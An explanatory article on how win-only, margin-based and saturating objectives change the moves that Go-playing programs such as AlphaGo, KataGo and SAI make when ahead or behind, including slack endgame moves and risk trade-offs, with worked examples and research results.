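# How reward shaping and score margins change the play of game-playing AI when ahead

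## What a game-playing program is built to maximize

A program that plays a game such as Go, chess or checkers needs an objective, a rule that turns the game's result into a number, and it picks the moves that should make that number largest. In a game with points, the designer can have the program maximize its chance of winning, its margin (its final score minus its opponent's), or a mixture of the two. The choice shows most clearly when the program is ahead. Programs that count only the win often give away points, pass, or move pieces without purpose, while programs that count the margin may risk a won game to win by more.

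A Go game ends with a tally of points, so a player can win by half a point or by the whole board. Chess has no such margin, since a game ends only in a win, a draw or a loss.

### Scores, komi and handicaps

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19 and sometimes 9 by 9 for a shorter game. Stones never move once placed, but a player who fills every empty point next to a connected block of enemy stones captures the block and removes it. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, each player then gets one point for every surviving stone and every empty point their stones enclose. Japanese rules count differently but usually produce the same winner.

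In Go, Black moves first, an advantage worth roughly five to seven points by the end of the game. To offset it, White receives extra points called komi, typically 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) includes a finished 9 by 9 game in which Black has 48 points on the board and White has 33. A komi of 6.5 raises White's score to 39.5, so the final margin is +8.5 for Black and −8.5 for White.

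The half point in a komi of 6.5 or 7.5 rules out draws, because the difference between the two counts on the board is a whole number. Somebody always wins, except in rare endless repetitions, which some rule sets declare to be no result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, notes that the margin usually moves in steps of two, because one player or the other usually owns every point at the end. On a full-size board with a komi of 7.5, Black can lose by 0.5 or win by 1.5 but will hardly ever win by 0.5.

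When players differ in strength, they can play a handicap game, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones or points. For a gap of one rank, White gives up the komi or keeps half a point of it to break ties. For larger gaps, the weaker player takes Black and starts with stones on the board, roughly one for each rank of difference among amateurs. Handicap games matter here because a program starts far ahead if it takes stones and far behind if it gives them.

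### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess programs of Deep Blue's generation combined a search that looked ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function, a handwritten formula that scored the positions the search reached. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to the earliest days of computer chess. The design never worked well in Go, where a player can have up to 361 legal moves and a stone's effect may only show after another 50 or 100 moves. According to Gelly and Silver, simple measures such as counting material, which work fairly well in chess and checkers, are close to useless in Go.

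Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, got around the missing formula by sampling. The program runs thousands of imagined continuations from the present position and rates each move by the average of their results. One pass of the search is a playout, and in the original version it goes like this:

1. Select. Starting from the present position, the search walks down the tree of moves it has already examined. At each position it takes the move with the best combination of a high average so far and few previous tries.
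2. Expand. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it.
3. Evaluate. From there, the program plays random or nearly random moves for both sides until the game is over, then scores the final board.
4. Average back. The search adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

A common rule for the selection step gives each move the score Q + c√(ln N / n). Here Q is the move's average result, n is the number of playouts in which it has been tried, N is the total number of playouts through the position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose a position has had 100 playouts, with a win counting 1 and a loss 0. Move A has an average of 0.60 after 80 tries, and move B has 0.50 after 20. With c at 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the next playout goes to B even though its average is lower. If that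 playout ends in a win, B's average rises by (1 − 0.50)/21, to about 0.52. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or, in many versions, the one it has tried most often.

The search averages results in the same way whatever they measure. In Gelly and Silver's pseudocode, a single line at the end of the simulated game sets the objective by returning whether Black has won. If a programmer changes that line to return Black's margin, the program maximizes points instead. The rest of the search stays the same, though the exploration constant c would need rescaling.

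### From random playouts to trained networks

Playing out random moves is a crude way to judge a position. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, relied largely on neural networks instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its policy networks, which suggest moves, and value networks, which evaluate positions. AlphaGo still played some fast simulated games to the end and combined their results with the value network's estimate. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the simulated games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that the program relies on its network alone to judge a position, so a playout stops at the new position and a single call to the network evaluates it.

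AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, with no human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the loop. A single network takes in the board and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and one number v, the value. The program plays against itself, using the search to pick each move. When a game ends, every position in it gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the loss

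(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities toward **π**, the proportions in which the search favoured each move. The third, weighted by a separate constant c, keeps the network's parameters θ small. The improved network then guides the next batch of games. In about three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 playouts per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

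The first term determines what v means. Predicting the average result minimizes the squared error, so for a type of position that the program wins 80% of the time, the best v is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general, v = 2w − 1, where w is the win probability, the program's estimate of its chance of winning from that position by any margin. A v of 0 means an even game, and a v of 0.96 means a 98% chance of winning.

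AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both games allow draws, so *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) labels a draw 0 and describes the program as maximizing the expected outcome rather than the probability of winning. In Go, which has no draws, the two goals are equivalent. Neither program receives the margin of victory, so the winner's positions in a game of Go get the label +1 whether the margin was half a point or 40.

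### Three shapes of utility

The objectives are easier to compare when each is written as a function u(x) that converts the final margin x into a utility. It matters that the program converts each margin before it averages the utilities.

The simplest objective is a step function, with u = +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, as in AlphaGo Zero. Gelly and Silver use labels of 1 and 0, which describe the same objective on a different scale. A straight line, u = x, makes every point count equally. A saturating curve is between the two: every point still counts, but less and less as the margin grows. A convenient formula is u = (2/π) arctan(x/19), where 19 is the width of the board. KataGo uses a curve of this family, scaled down and re-centred during play, as a score utility (a term added to the objective that rewards a larger margin).

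| Result | Step | Straight line | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 40 | +1 | +40 | +0.72 |
| Win by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.02 |
| Loss by 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

(Forty is a round figure. With a half-point komi the real margin would be 39.5 or 40.5.)

The columns use different units, so values are comparable only within a column. The step rises by 2 between a loss by 0.5 and a win by 0.5, then stays flat for the next 39.5 points. This leaves room for slack moves, which give away points without changing who wins. The straight line rises by 1 for every point, including the one that turns a narrow loss into a narrow win, so the next 39.5 points add 39.5. The saturating curve rises by 0.31 over the first ten points of a lead but by only 0.08 between 30 and 40. By itself, this curve barely separates a narrow win from a narrow loss, so Wu adds it to a step to give winning a distinct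 extra reward.

The three shapes can lead to different moves. Suppose four playouts through one of Black's moves end with margins of +11.5, +5.5, +1.5 and −2.5. The step averages +0.5, which corresponds to a win probability of 75%. The straight line averages +4.0, which is an estimate of Black's lead, the expected margin from the present position. The saturating curve averages about +0.12. If four playouts through a second move all end at +1.5, that move averages +1 on the step, +1.5 on the straight line and about +0.05 on the curve. A program that maximizes the step plays the second move, and a program that maximizes either of the other two plays the first.

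In Go, a win by any margin counts the same, which favours rewarding a program only for winning. Programmers have often used the score anyway. Gelly and Silver describe several learning programs from before the AlphaGo era that were trained on final territory, including NeuroGo III, which won a silver medal on the 9 by 9 board at the 2003 Computer Go Olympiad. They also report that the win-or-loss signal had proven more successful, which they call surprising because it carries less information than the score.

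### Training objective and search objective

In a program with a trained network, the objective determines both the labels the network learns from during training and the quantity the search averages during play. AlphaGo Zero uses the same objective for both, because its search averages the network's value directly. But a network can also learn to predict the margin while the search still averages only wins and losses, and a search can convert a network's predictions into a new utility without retraining the network. A remedy for odd play when ahead may therefore change either the training labels or the quantity the search averages.

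Changing the search takes much less computing than retraining the network. KataGo, which Wu designed to economize on computing, still needed 19 days of training on up to 28 graphics processors, whereas a change to the search takes effect on the next move. But the search can only use the network's output. A value of 0.96 could mean a half-point lead with three moves left or a 40-point lead in the middle of the game, and the search can't tell which from that number alone. Older programs that use random playouts don't have this problem, because every playout ends on a board that the program can count.

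Changing the komi during the search has a similar limit, because the network must be able to judge positions under an unusual komi. Wu notes that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go were built for a single board size and set of rules. KataGo takes the komi as an input and was trained on games with different komi, mostly within a point or two of 7 but spread much more widely in 5% of games. Another 5% were handicap games.

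Self-play also links the two objectives because the network learns from games the search produces. If the search gives no weight to points once the game is decided, the training games will contain careless endings, and a network trained on them to predict margins will predict the margins that careless play produces. Some games may end without a final score. AlphaGo Zero's self-play allowed resignation when the search's value fell below a threshold, which is harmless if the label records only the winner. KataGo's training games run to the end, partly so that every game provides a final score for training.

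## Why programs that count only wins give away points when ahead

A program that maximizes its win probability has no reason to value a larger margin for its own sake, but it has no reason to give points away either. As one player argued on a Go forum, in a thread that Spight titled *Bad endgames by bots*, giving up points for nothing doesn't improve the program's chances of winning. The flat part of the step utility therefore only partly explains why these programs give away points when ahead.

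Programs that count only wins give away points when ahead for three reasons, though the resulting moves look much the same on the board. Sometimes every sensible move wins, so the program's choice among them is arbitrary. Sometimes the better move has a slightly higher win probability, but the difference is too small for the search to detect. And sometimes the program trades points for safety, which raises its chance of winning.

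### When every move wins

Suppose Black is 8.5 points ahead late in a game, and the remaining moves can shift the margin by at most 6 points. Black wins whether it gets all of those points or none. Unless Black endangers its own stones, every playout ends in a win, so every candidate move averages exactly 1.

When moves have the same average result, the basic search sends each new playout to the move that has had the fewest. The playouts therefore spread out evenly, and the final choice depends on chance or a detail of the programming. In programs with a trained network, the network's move probabilities may still favour the move worth the most points if the network learned from games in which the players cared about points.

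A program that chooses arbitrarily among winning moves loses points on average. In a typical endgame position, one or two moves gain the most and many others gain less, so a random choice will usually gain less than the best move, and the opponent can take the points the program leaves. The losses tend to stop when the lead is down to half a point. Another slip would then change the winner, so good and bad moves have different win probabilities again and the search can distinguish them. A program indifferent to the margin should therefore let its lead shrink almost to nothing but still win, provided it reads the position correctly.

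### When the difference is too small to detect

Earlier in the game, a lead rarely guarantees a win, so a better move still raises the win probability slightly. A simple model of this effect assumes that the final margin follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on the program's lead, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The win probability is then Φ(lead/10), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A one-point mistake lowers that probability to Φ((lead − 1)/10).

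Now suppose the search runs n independent playouts for each of two moves, one correct and one a point worse. A win-or-loss result with win probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For the true difference d = p₁ − p₂ to equal two standard errors, which would put the better move on top about 98% of the time, n has to be

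n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

In a level game, n = 4 × (0.2500 + 0.2484) / 0.0398², or about 1,260. With a 25-point lead, n is about 14,500. If the search averages scores instead, the variance of each result is 100 and the difference is one point, so n = 4 × (100 + 100) / 1² = 800 at any lead.

| Lead | Win probability, correct move | Win probability, one-point mistake | Difference (percentage points) | Win/loss playouts per move | Score playouts per move |
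|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 1,260 | 800 |
| 25 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 14,500 | 800 |
| 40 | 99.997% | 99.995% | 0.0016 | 1.2 million | 800 |

Results also become less noisy as the lead grows, because nearly all of them are wins, but the difference between the moves shrinks faster. Between a level game and a 25-point lead, the noise falls by a factor of about six, while the difference falls by a factor of 20. If a program 25 points ahead ran only 1,260 playouts per move, it would expect about 8 losses after the correct move and 10 after the mistake, and chance can easily reverse a gap that small. At a lead of 40, the difference is too small to affect the program's choice in practice.

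These numbers only illustrate the effect and don't measure it in a real program, because network-guided search doesn't sample independently. It sends more playouts to promising moves, and many playouts pass through the same positions. The network's value is also an estimate with errors, rather than a random win or loss. If those errors are larger than 0.2 percentage points, the program may rank the two moves wrongly, and more playouts won't help where the network repeats the same error.

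Researchers in computer Go have given much the same diagnosis. Baudiš (2011) attributes the poor moves of Monte Carlo programs in very lopsided positions to a low signal-to-noise ratio, and Althöfer (2012) quotes that description with approval. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, reach it from another direction. They model the win probability as an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

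where m is the lead and β measures how firmly the lead predicts the winner. The slope of this curve is βp(1 − p). It is 0.25β when p is 50% and about 0.01β when p is 99%, so a point matters roughly 25 times less. They liken this to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, in which the signal that should correct the network becomes too small to be useful.

### Laziness in a very simple game

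Go is too complicated to show the mechanism in isolation, so Althöfer (2008) invented a simple game, the Double Step Race, in *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations*. Black and White each have one stone in a separate lane. They take turns, Black first, moving their stone forward one or two squares, and the first to reach the end wins. Moving two squares is always a best move, and moving one is at best equally good.

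Black started every race 6 squares from the goal, while White's distance ranged from 3 to 10. Both sides used the simplest Monte Carlo method, which plays n random games after each possible move and picks the move with more wins. Althöfer ran 10,000 races for each combination of distance and n, and counted how often Black opened with a single step, which is always a mistake with 6 squares to go.

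| White's distance | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, n = 16 | 17.8% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 41.9% | 49.1% |
| Single steps, n = 64 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 44.5% |

With correct play, Black wins whenever White's distance is 5 or more. The program made mistakes least often in the close races, at distances of 5 and 6. At a distance of 10, where Black is far ahead, it was not much better than a coin toss, even with 64 random games per move.

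The game is small enough to calculate why this happens. When White has 10 squares to go and Black opens with a double step, Black wins every possible random continuation. After a single step, White can win only if its next five moves are all doubles (a 1 in 32 chance) and Black's next four are all singles (1 in 16), so Black still wins 511 out of 512 random games on average. The chance that Black wins all 64 random games after a single step is (511/512)⁶⁴, or 88%. The two moves then tie, and if the program chooses evenly between them, it plays a single step 44% of the time overall, close to Althöfer's count of 44.5%.

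When both players have 6 squares to go, Black wins 84% of random games after a double step and 58% after a single, and 16 games are usually enough to show a gap of that size. Althöfer gives the same explanation, that in lopsided races all moves score close to 1 or all score close to 0, so a poor move often gets the highest score. His results show that counting only wins and losses can cause slack moves even in a game without Go's complexities. They don't measure how often a strong Go program plays such moves, because his program had no search tree and no network.

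### AlphaGo's narrow wins

The best-known observations of slack play in a strong program come from Michael Redmond, a Go professional of the highest rank who commentated on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Early in 2017, a later version of AlphaGo called Master played 60 games against top human players. Redmond says in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond’s AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017) that Master had an early advantage in almost all of them, but that it had "a disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and so won by the smallest possible margin.

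Redmond's remarks on AlphaGo's games against itself are more mixed. DeepMind published 50 of these games after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, in May 2017. Redmond found that the program had "changed dramatically" since the Master series, though he still seems to have expected narrow results. In the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, he previewed his review of game 44 by promising a wild fight that ends with "a half point difference of course". But the journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4* reports that the territory in that game was close throughout, and that correct play in the final fight led to a half-point result.

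A narrow win is therefore weak evidence of slack play. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point in the first game of their match, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* reported, but we would have to analyze the moves to know whether the game was close or AlphaGo gave up points from a comfortable lead. Morandin and colleagues point to moves 210 and 214 of one published AlphaGo game as examples of slack moves, and say that many of the games AlphaGo played to the end contain others.

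SAI's developers compared their program, which can aim for larger margins, with Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the design of AlphaGo Zero. They could not test AlphaGo itself because DeepMind has never released it. Each program played 200 games as White on a 9 by 9 board against the same weaker opponent. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then separately reviewed 20 wins by each program, with the games shuffled and anonymized. They found no slack moves in 18 of SAI's 20 wins, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points and Leela Zero's was 6.3.

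Leela Zero and SAI have different networks, so the objective may not account for the whole gap. A second comparison in the same paper holds the networks fixed and changes only the quantity the search averages. Three strong SAI networks, playing White against that same opponent, won by 7.5 points on average when the search used the plain win probability. With the setting that aims for a larger win, they won by 16.6, so the win-only search evidently gave up about nine points a game. Their win rate fell from 97.2% to 96.5% with the higher-aiming setting, a drop small enough to be chance.

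SAI also played against people, with its search set to count only wins. It beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength, by 2.5 points in an even game, and its own evaluations suggest that it began to play slack moves as early as move 20. Later in the match it won a game that it started with a 6-point penalty. Morandin and colleagues take this as indirect confirmation that it had been winning by less than it could have, though five games against one player are limited evidence.

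None of these results separates indifference from a weak signal. That would require knowing whether the better move really had a higher win probability in each position, which nobody can usually work out on a full-size board until the last few moves.

### Strange moves when every option seems to lose

The win probability curve is as flat at the bottom as it is at the top. In the bell-curve example, a one-point mistake by a player already 25 points behind lowers the chance of winning by about 0.15 percentage points, and the search would need about 18,000 playouts per move to detect it. Althöfer's races show the same pattern. When White had only 3 squares to go, Black could not win against correct play, and with 16 random games per move Black opened with a single step in 17.8% of races, compared with 4.0% when White had 5 squares to go.

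AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol is the famous case of a program playing badly from behind. AlphaGo had won the first three games and played Black in the fourth. Lee's move 78, a surprising play in the centre, led AlphaGo to make a mistake on the next move. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes posts by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that made no sense to the commentators, and resigned after move 180.

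In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf picks out AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and each either lost points or used up future opportunities. Kierulf attributes them to the way Monte Carlo search averages over the opponent's replies. The search finds the refutation, but some of its playouts follow replies that ignore the threat. AlphaGo does very well in those playouts, so the average makes the threat look better than it is.

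This flaw in the averaging matters more to the losing side. A program that is already winning has little to gain from an opponent's blunder, so the flaw rarely changes its choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a losing program has a 25% chance of winning after a quiet move. After a threat, it has a 23% chance if the opponent answers correctly and a 90% chance if not. If 95% of the playouts after the threat follow the correct answer, the average is 0.95 × 23 + 0.05 × 90 = 26.4%, so the program prefers the threat. Now suppose the program is ahead, and its chances are 92% after the quiet move, 90% after a correct answer to the threat and 98% after a wrong one. With the same share of correct answers, the average for the threat is 90.4%, so the program plays the quiet move.

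9to5Google quoted a similar account at the time from Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University. He wrote that when all the reasonable moves have a low win probability, AlphaGo plays moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point. That might be a sensible gamble against a weak opponent, but against Lee Sedol a threat with an obvious answer only lost points.

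This makes game 4 a less exact counterpart to slack play when ahead than it first appears. DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when its estimate of its winning chances fell below 20%, so the estimate presumably stayed above that level for most of the game. At 20%, a one-point mistake in the bell-curve example still lowers the chance of winning by 2.7 percentage points, so the signal is nearly as strong as in a level game. Kierulf's explanation, that the search averaged over bad replies, fits the moves better than a vanishing signal does, but Kierulf based it on AlphaGo's published design and had no access to its search.

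Move 79 also does not look like a slack move from a program with a safe lead, since an estimate of 70% is far from the flat part of the curve. Redmond went over the game the next day and became convinced that Lee's move 78 did not work. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that DeepMind's team was still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

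### Whether slack moves do any harm

Slack moves leave the game won, and against weak opponents they seem to be only a matter of style. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, even though the reviewers found slack moves in 9 of the 20 they examined. In Althöfer's most lopsided races, with 16 random games per move, Black opened with a mistake almost half the time and still won all 10,000 races.

Slack moves are harmless, though, only if the program is right about its lead and then plays accurately enough to keep what remains of it. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), Redmond wondered whether Master had misread a 60-move sequence while "closing up shop" in a game it wrongly judged to be won.

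Althöfer's results bear on the second condition. With 16 random games per move, Black won 95.6% of the races in which White had 5 squares to go, but only 92.6% of those in which White had 6, even though the second race was easier for Black. The same reversal appears at every setting from 8 random games per move upwards, and Althöfer relates it to the laziness in Black's opening moves. In both races, a single step at the start turns Black's won position into a lost one. Laziness did no harm when Black was too far ahead to lose, but it lost Black games when a mistake could still give away the lead.

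Go programmers saw a similar problem. In a message Althöfer quotes, Gian-Carlo Pascutto had less and less doubt that the effect existed and that it hurt playing strength. Baudiš notes that the problem often appears in high-handicap games, where the program's head start is "in some sense a disadvantage" against a strong human. The large lead weakens the signal from the first move, and the opponent has the whole game to collect the points the program gives away.

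A large concession can also reopen a game that was nearly over. In game 10 of AlphaGo's games against itself, White was ahead and the position looked ready for a peaceful endgame. According to Redmond's commentary in the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews*, within a few moves White gave away about 20 points in an unexpected trade, and the game turned into a fight that endangered ten groups of stones. The trade may have been a miscalculation or had some hidden merit, but it clearly made the rest of the game harder to play.

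A program that stops giving away points only when its lead is down to half a point has no room for error. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested how well a strong program keeps such a lead. They started from composed endgame puzzles in which White, to move, wins by exactly half a point with perfect play, and used an exact solver to follow the winning line and produce further positions. KataGo played White against the solver, with 500 playouts per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games from one set of 126 positions, and in every game from an easier set.

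Husna and Müller also looked at positions where one move was the most valuable as defined by combinatorial game theory, which measures how much each move improves the local position. In the harder set, KataGo with 100 playouts found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the most valuable move only 85.0% of the time. In the easier set, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. A less valuable move that still wins does no immediate harm, but they trace some of KataGo's losing moves to the same weakness, which is that the network had not learned the correct relative values of similar moves.

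Composed puzzles are harder than most real endgames, and no human opponent plays them perfectly, so 9.2% is not an estimate of how often half-point leads are lost in real games. KataGo is also a favourable test case in one respect, because its score utility gives the network some training during self-play in distinguishing two-point moves from one-point moves. A program trained only to win gets that training mainly from games that stay close until the end.

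## How the objective sets the program's appetite for risk

A program that counts only wins may also give away points because a smaller lead can be safer. A Go player who is ahead can spend a move protecting a group of stones that was probably safe anyway, or answer a threat in the simplest way and let the opponent keep a few points. Both choices lower the expected margin but remove some ways to lose, so whether a program makes them depends on its objective.

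### Why a leader pays for safety

Suppose again that the final margin follows a bell curve centred on the lead, m, with a standard deviation of s. The player wins if the margin is above zero, so

win probability = Φ(m/s)

The earlier example held s at 10 and changed only the lead, but a move can change both. Invading the opponent's territory usually raises s, because the invading stones may live or die. Connecting two groups or closing a boundary usually lowers it.

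A leader gains from lowering s, because m is positive and a smaller s makes m/s larger. A trailing player gains from raising s, because m is negative and a larger s brings m/s closer to zero. In a level game m is zero, so s makes no difference.

| Situation | Lead (m) | Standard deviation (s) | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| Ahead, after paying 2 points to halve s | 3 | 5 | 73% |
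| Behind | −5 | 10 | 31% |
| Behind, after paying 2 points to double s | −7 | 20 | 36% |

Both players in the table give up two points on average, and both improve their chances of winning.

The formula also shows how many points of lead a player who is ahead should be willing to give up to reduce s. An extra point of lead raises the win probability by φ(m/s)/s, where φ is the height of the bell curve, and a one-point cut in s raises it by mφ(m/s)/s². Dividing the second by the first shows that a one-point cut in s is worth m/s points of lead. When s is 10, that is half a point for a player 5 points ahead and 2.5 points for a player 25 points ahead.

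For a large change such as halving s, the leader should be willing to give up as much as half the lead. A player 25 points ahead who gives up 12 of them to halve s goes from a 99.4% chance of winning to 99.5%. This is correct play for a program that maximizes only its chance of winning, even though it looks like a terrible endgame to a spectator. In practice, the search may not detect such a small gain, because the signal is weak in lopsided positions.

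Real Go scores often don't follow a normal distribution, which is assumed for convenience. In *MonteGNU. Stat questions*, a post to the mailing list of the open-source program GNU Go, Baeckeroot (2006) asked whether ranking moves by average score divided by standard deviation is the same as ranking them by win probability. Farnebäck (2006) replied that the two are equivalent if the scores are normally distributed, but that this assumption is incorrect.

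The difference can be large when one big group may die. Suppose a move wins by 5 points in 90% of cases and loses by 40 in the other 10%. Its average margin m is +0.5 and its standard deviation s is 13.5, so its chance of winning is 51% by the formula but actually 90%. By the ratio m/s, it ranks below a move whose margin follows a bell curve with m = 3 and s = 10, although that move wins only 62% of the time. For a program that maximizes wins, a loss by 40 is no worse than a loss by 1, so it should avoid outcomes that cross from winning to losing but has no reason to avoid variance as such.

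### What a program that maximizes the margin does

A straight-line objective ignores the spread of outcomes altogether. Consider a choice between two moves:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| If it works | Win by 1 (95%) | Win by 40 (60%) |
| If it fails | Lose by 1 (5%) | Lose by 20 (40%) |
| Average margin | +0.9 | +16 |
| Win probability | 95% | 60% |

A program that maximizes its win probability plays A, and a program that maximizes its margin plays B. Over 100 such games, B would gain about 1,600 points and 60 wins, against 90 points and 95 wins for A. (A saturating score utility would also prefer B if the program used it without a separate reward for winning.)

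A margin maximizer is neutral about risk: it won't give up expected points to narrow or widen the spread of possible scores. Compared with a program that maximizes its chance of winning, it therefore looks reckless when ahead and too cautious when behind. It would make neither of the two-point trades in the earlier table.

The margin maximizer's choice between two moves also doesn't depend on who is winning. Suppose the program were 25 points further ahead, so that every margin in the example rose by 25. Move A would then win by 26 or 24, and move B would win by 65 or 5. The margin maximizer would still choose B for its larger average, but the gamble would now be harmless because both moves always win. To play for points without endangering wins, a program needs to treat these two situations differently, which it can't do if its objective rises in a straight line with the margin.

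### Needless invasions in territory-counting programs

Before the Monte Carlo period, Go programs mostly searched for the position with the best territory count. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, argued that this would suit a gambling match at "a dollar a point" but is wrong for a tournament, where every win counts the same. According to Chen, a program that is comfortably ahead will easily make the mistake of invading, because its count may show a drastic reduction in the opponent's territory afterward. Human players who are ahead avoid invasions and fights to keep the result more certain.

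Chen's program, Go Intellect, lost a game this way in the FOST Cup, a computer Go championship. It was playing Black and led by about 20 points. Chen judged that one move would have secured Black's group on the left side and practically guaranteed the win. Go Intellect instead played a move that seemed to gain more territory within the range of its search. White later killed the group and won.

Counting territory can lead a program to choose the wrong move even when it estimates the danger correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black has one doubtful group worth 30 points, which go to Black if the group lives and to White if it dies, and that White is 10 points ahead on the rest of the board. Black therefore wins by 20 if the group lives and loses by 40 if it dies. A protecting move makes the group safe and guarantees the 20-point win. An invasion gains 15 points elsewhere but leaves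 the group with an 80% chance of living, so Black either wins by 35 or loses by 25, for an average margin of +23. A program that counts territory chooses the invasion because it averages three points more, and so accepts a 20% chance of losing a game that the protecting move would have won.

The FOST Cup game is weaker evidence than this example, because Go Intellect may simply have missed the danger to its group. A better objective wouldn't have corrected that mistake. Chen's own trial suggests how much this matters. He built an experimental version of Go Intellect that maximized an estimated win probability, calculated from the territory count and from how much of the board was still open. After move 100, the estimate was

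win probability = ½ × (1 + S/F)

where S is the program's lead and F is the number of empty points on boundaries that the players haven't yet settled. A 20-point lead with 40 such points left gives 75%.

The experimental version worked well when there were no unsettled groups. When groups were fighting, it was slightly weaker than the regular program because it couldn't estimate the probabilities of the different outcomes accurately enough.

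Chen had more success with two corrections to the territory-counting version. When the estimated chance of winning was high, the first correction gave less weight to the routines that suggest attacks and invasions and more to those that suggest protective moves. When the chance was low, it did the reverse. The second added 10 points to the territory count if the chance of winning was above 99% and subtracted 10 if it was below 1%. In the example above, that bonus would raise the protecting move's count from 20 to 30, while the invasion's would stay at 23. Chen reports that both corrections made the program stronger, though he gives no match results.

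### Win rate and average score in early Monte Carlo Go

Monte Carlo search made win probability much easier to estimate, but not all of the first successful programs used it. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* introduced Crazy Stone, the program that established the combination of random games and a growing search tree. Coulom states plainly that its search averaged the final scores of the simulated games, although Morandin and colleagues cite the paper among the early works that used a win-or-loss reward.

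The win rates in Coulom's paper don't settle whether it is better to average scores or count wins. On the 9 by 9 board, Crazy Stone, which averaged scores, won 61% of 100 games against Indigo, an older Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, it won 25% with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. It also won an online tournament ahead of eight other participants, though Coulom attributed that largely to luck. Averaging scores was evidently good enough for a competitive program in 2006. But Crazy Stone and Indigo also differed in their search and in how they simulated games, and Coulom's matches did not include a version of Crazy Stone that counted wins.

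Other programmers were already trying the alternative of counting only wins and losses. Baeckeroot had replaced the score with +1 or −1 in MonteGNU, a Monte Carlo experiment based on GNU Go. MoGo, which led the rankings of a 9 by 9 computer Go server from August 2006, gave each simulated game a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss. Wang and Gelly write in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* that this was "much more robust" than using the territory score. The choice was less obvious then than it seems now, and some programmers still found that average scores made their programs stronger.

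By November 2007, Crazy Stone had also switched. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) describes a program that picks the move with the best winning rate. One of its slides on the program's playing style is titled "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". Both results fit the step objective, which ignores the margin of a win or loss.

One likely reason for the greater robustness is that random playouts produce extreme scores. If one playout in 100 ends with Black owning the whole 9 by 9 board when it would otherwise have won by a point, the average score rises by about 0.8 points, but the number of wins doesn't change. If the program averages scores, such results can easily decide which of two moves it picks, particularly when the moves are close.

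The earlier calculation, in which the average score needed fewer playouts than the win rate to find the better move, assumed that a one-point mistake shifts all the possible results by one point and leaves their spread unchanged. When the spread differs, the average score can quickly lead the program to a move that wins less often. In the choice between moves A and B, about 15 independent playouts per move are enough to put B's average score two standard errors ahead, although B wins less often. More playouts only make the program more likely to choose B.

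Morandin and colleagues make a similar argument about programs with trained networks. They write that if AlphaGo Zero's method used the score difference as its reward, a small chance of winning by a huge margin could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, and the program would play worse. For example, a move that wins by 60.5 points 20% of the time and loses by 10.5 points otherwise has an average margin of +3.7 points. A program that maximizes margin would choose it over move A, which wins 95% of the time.

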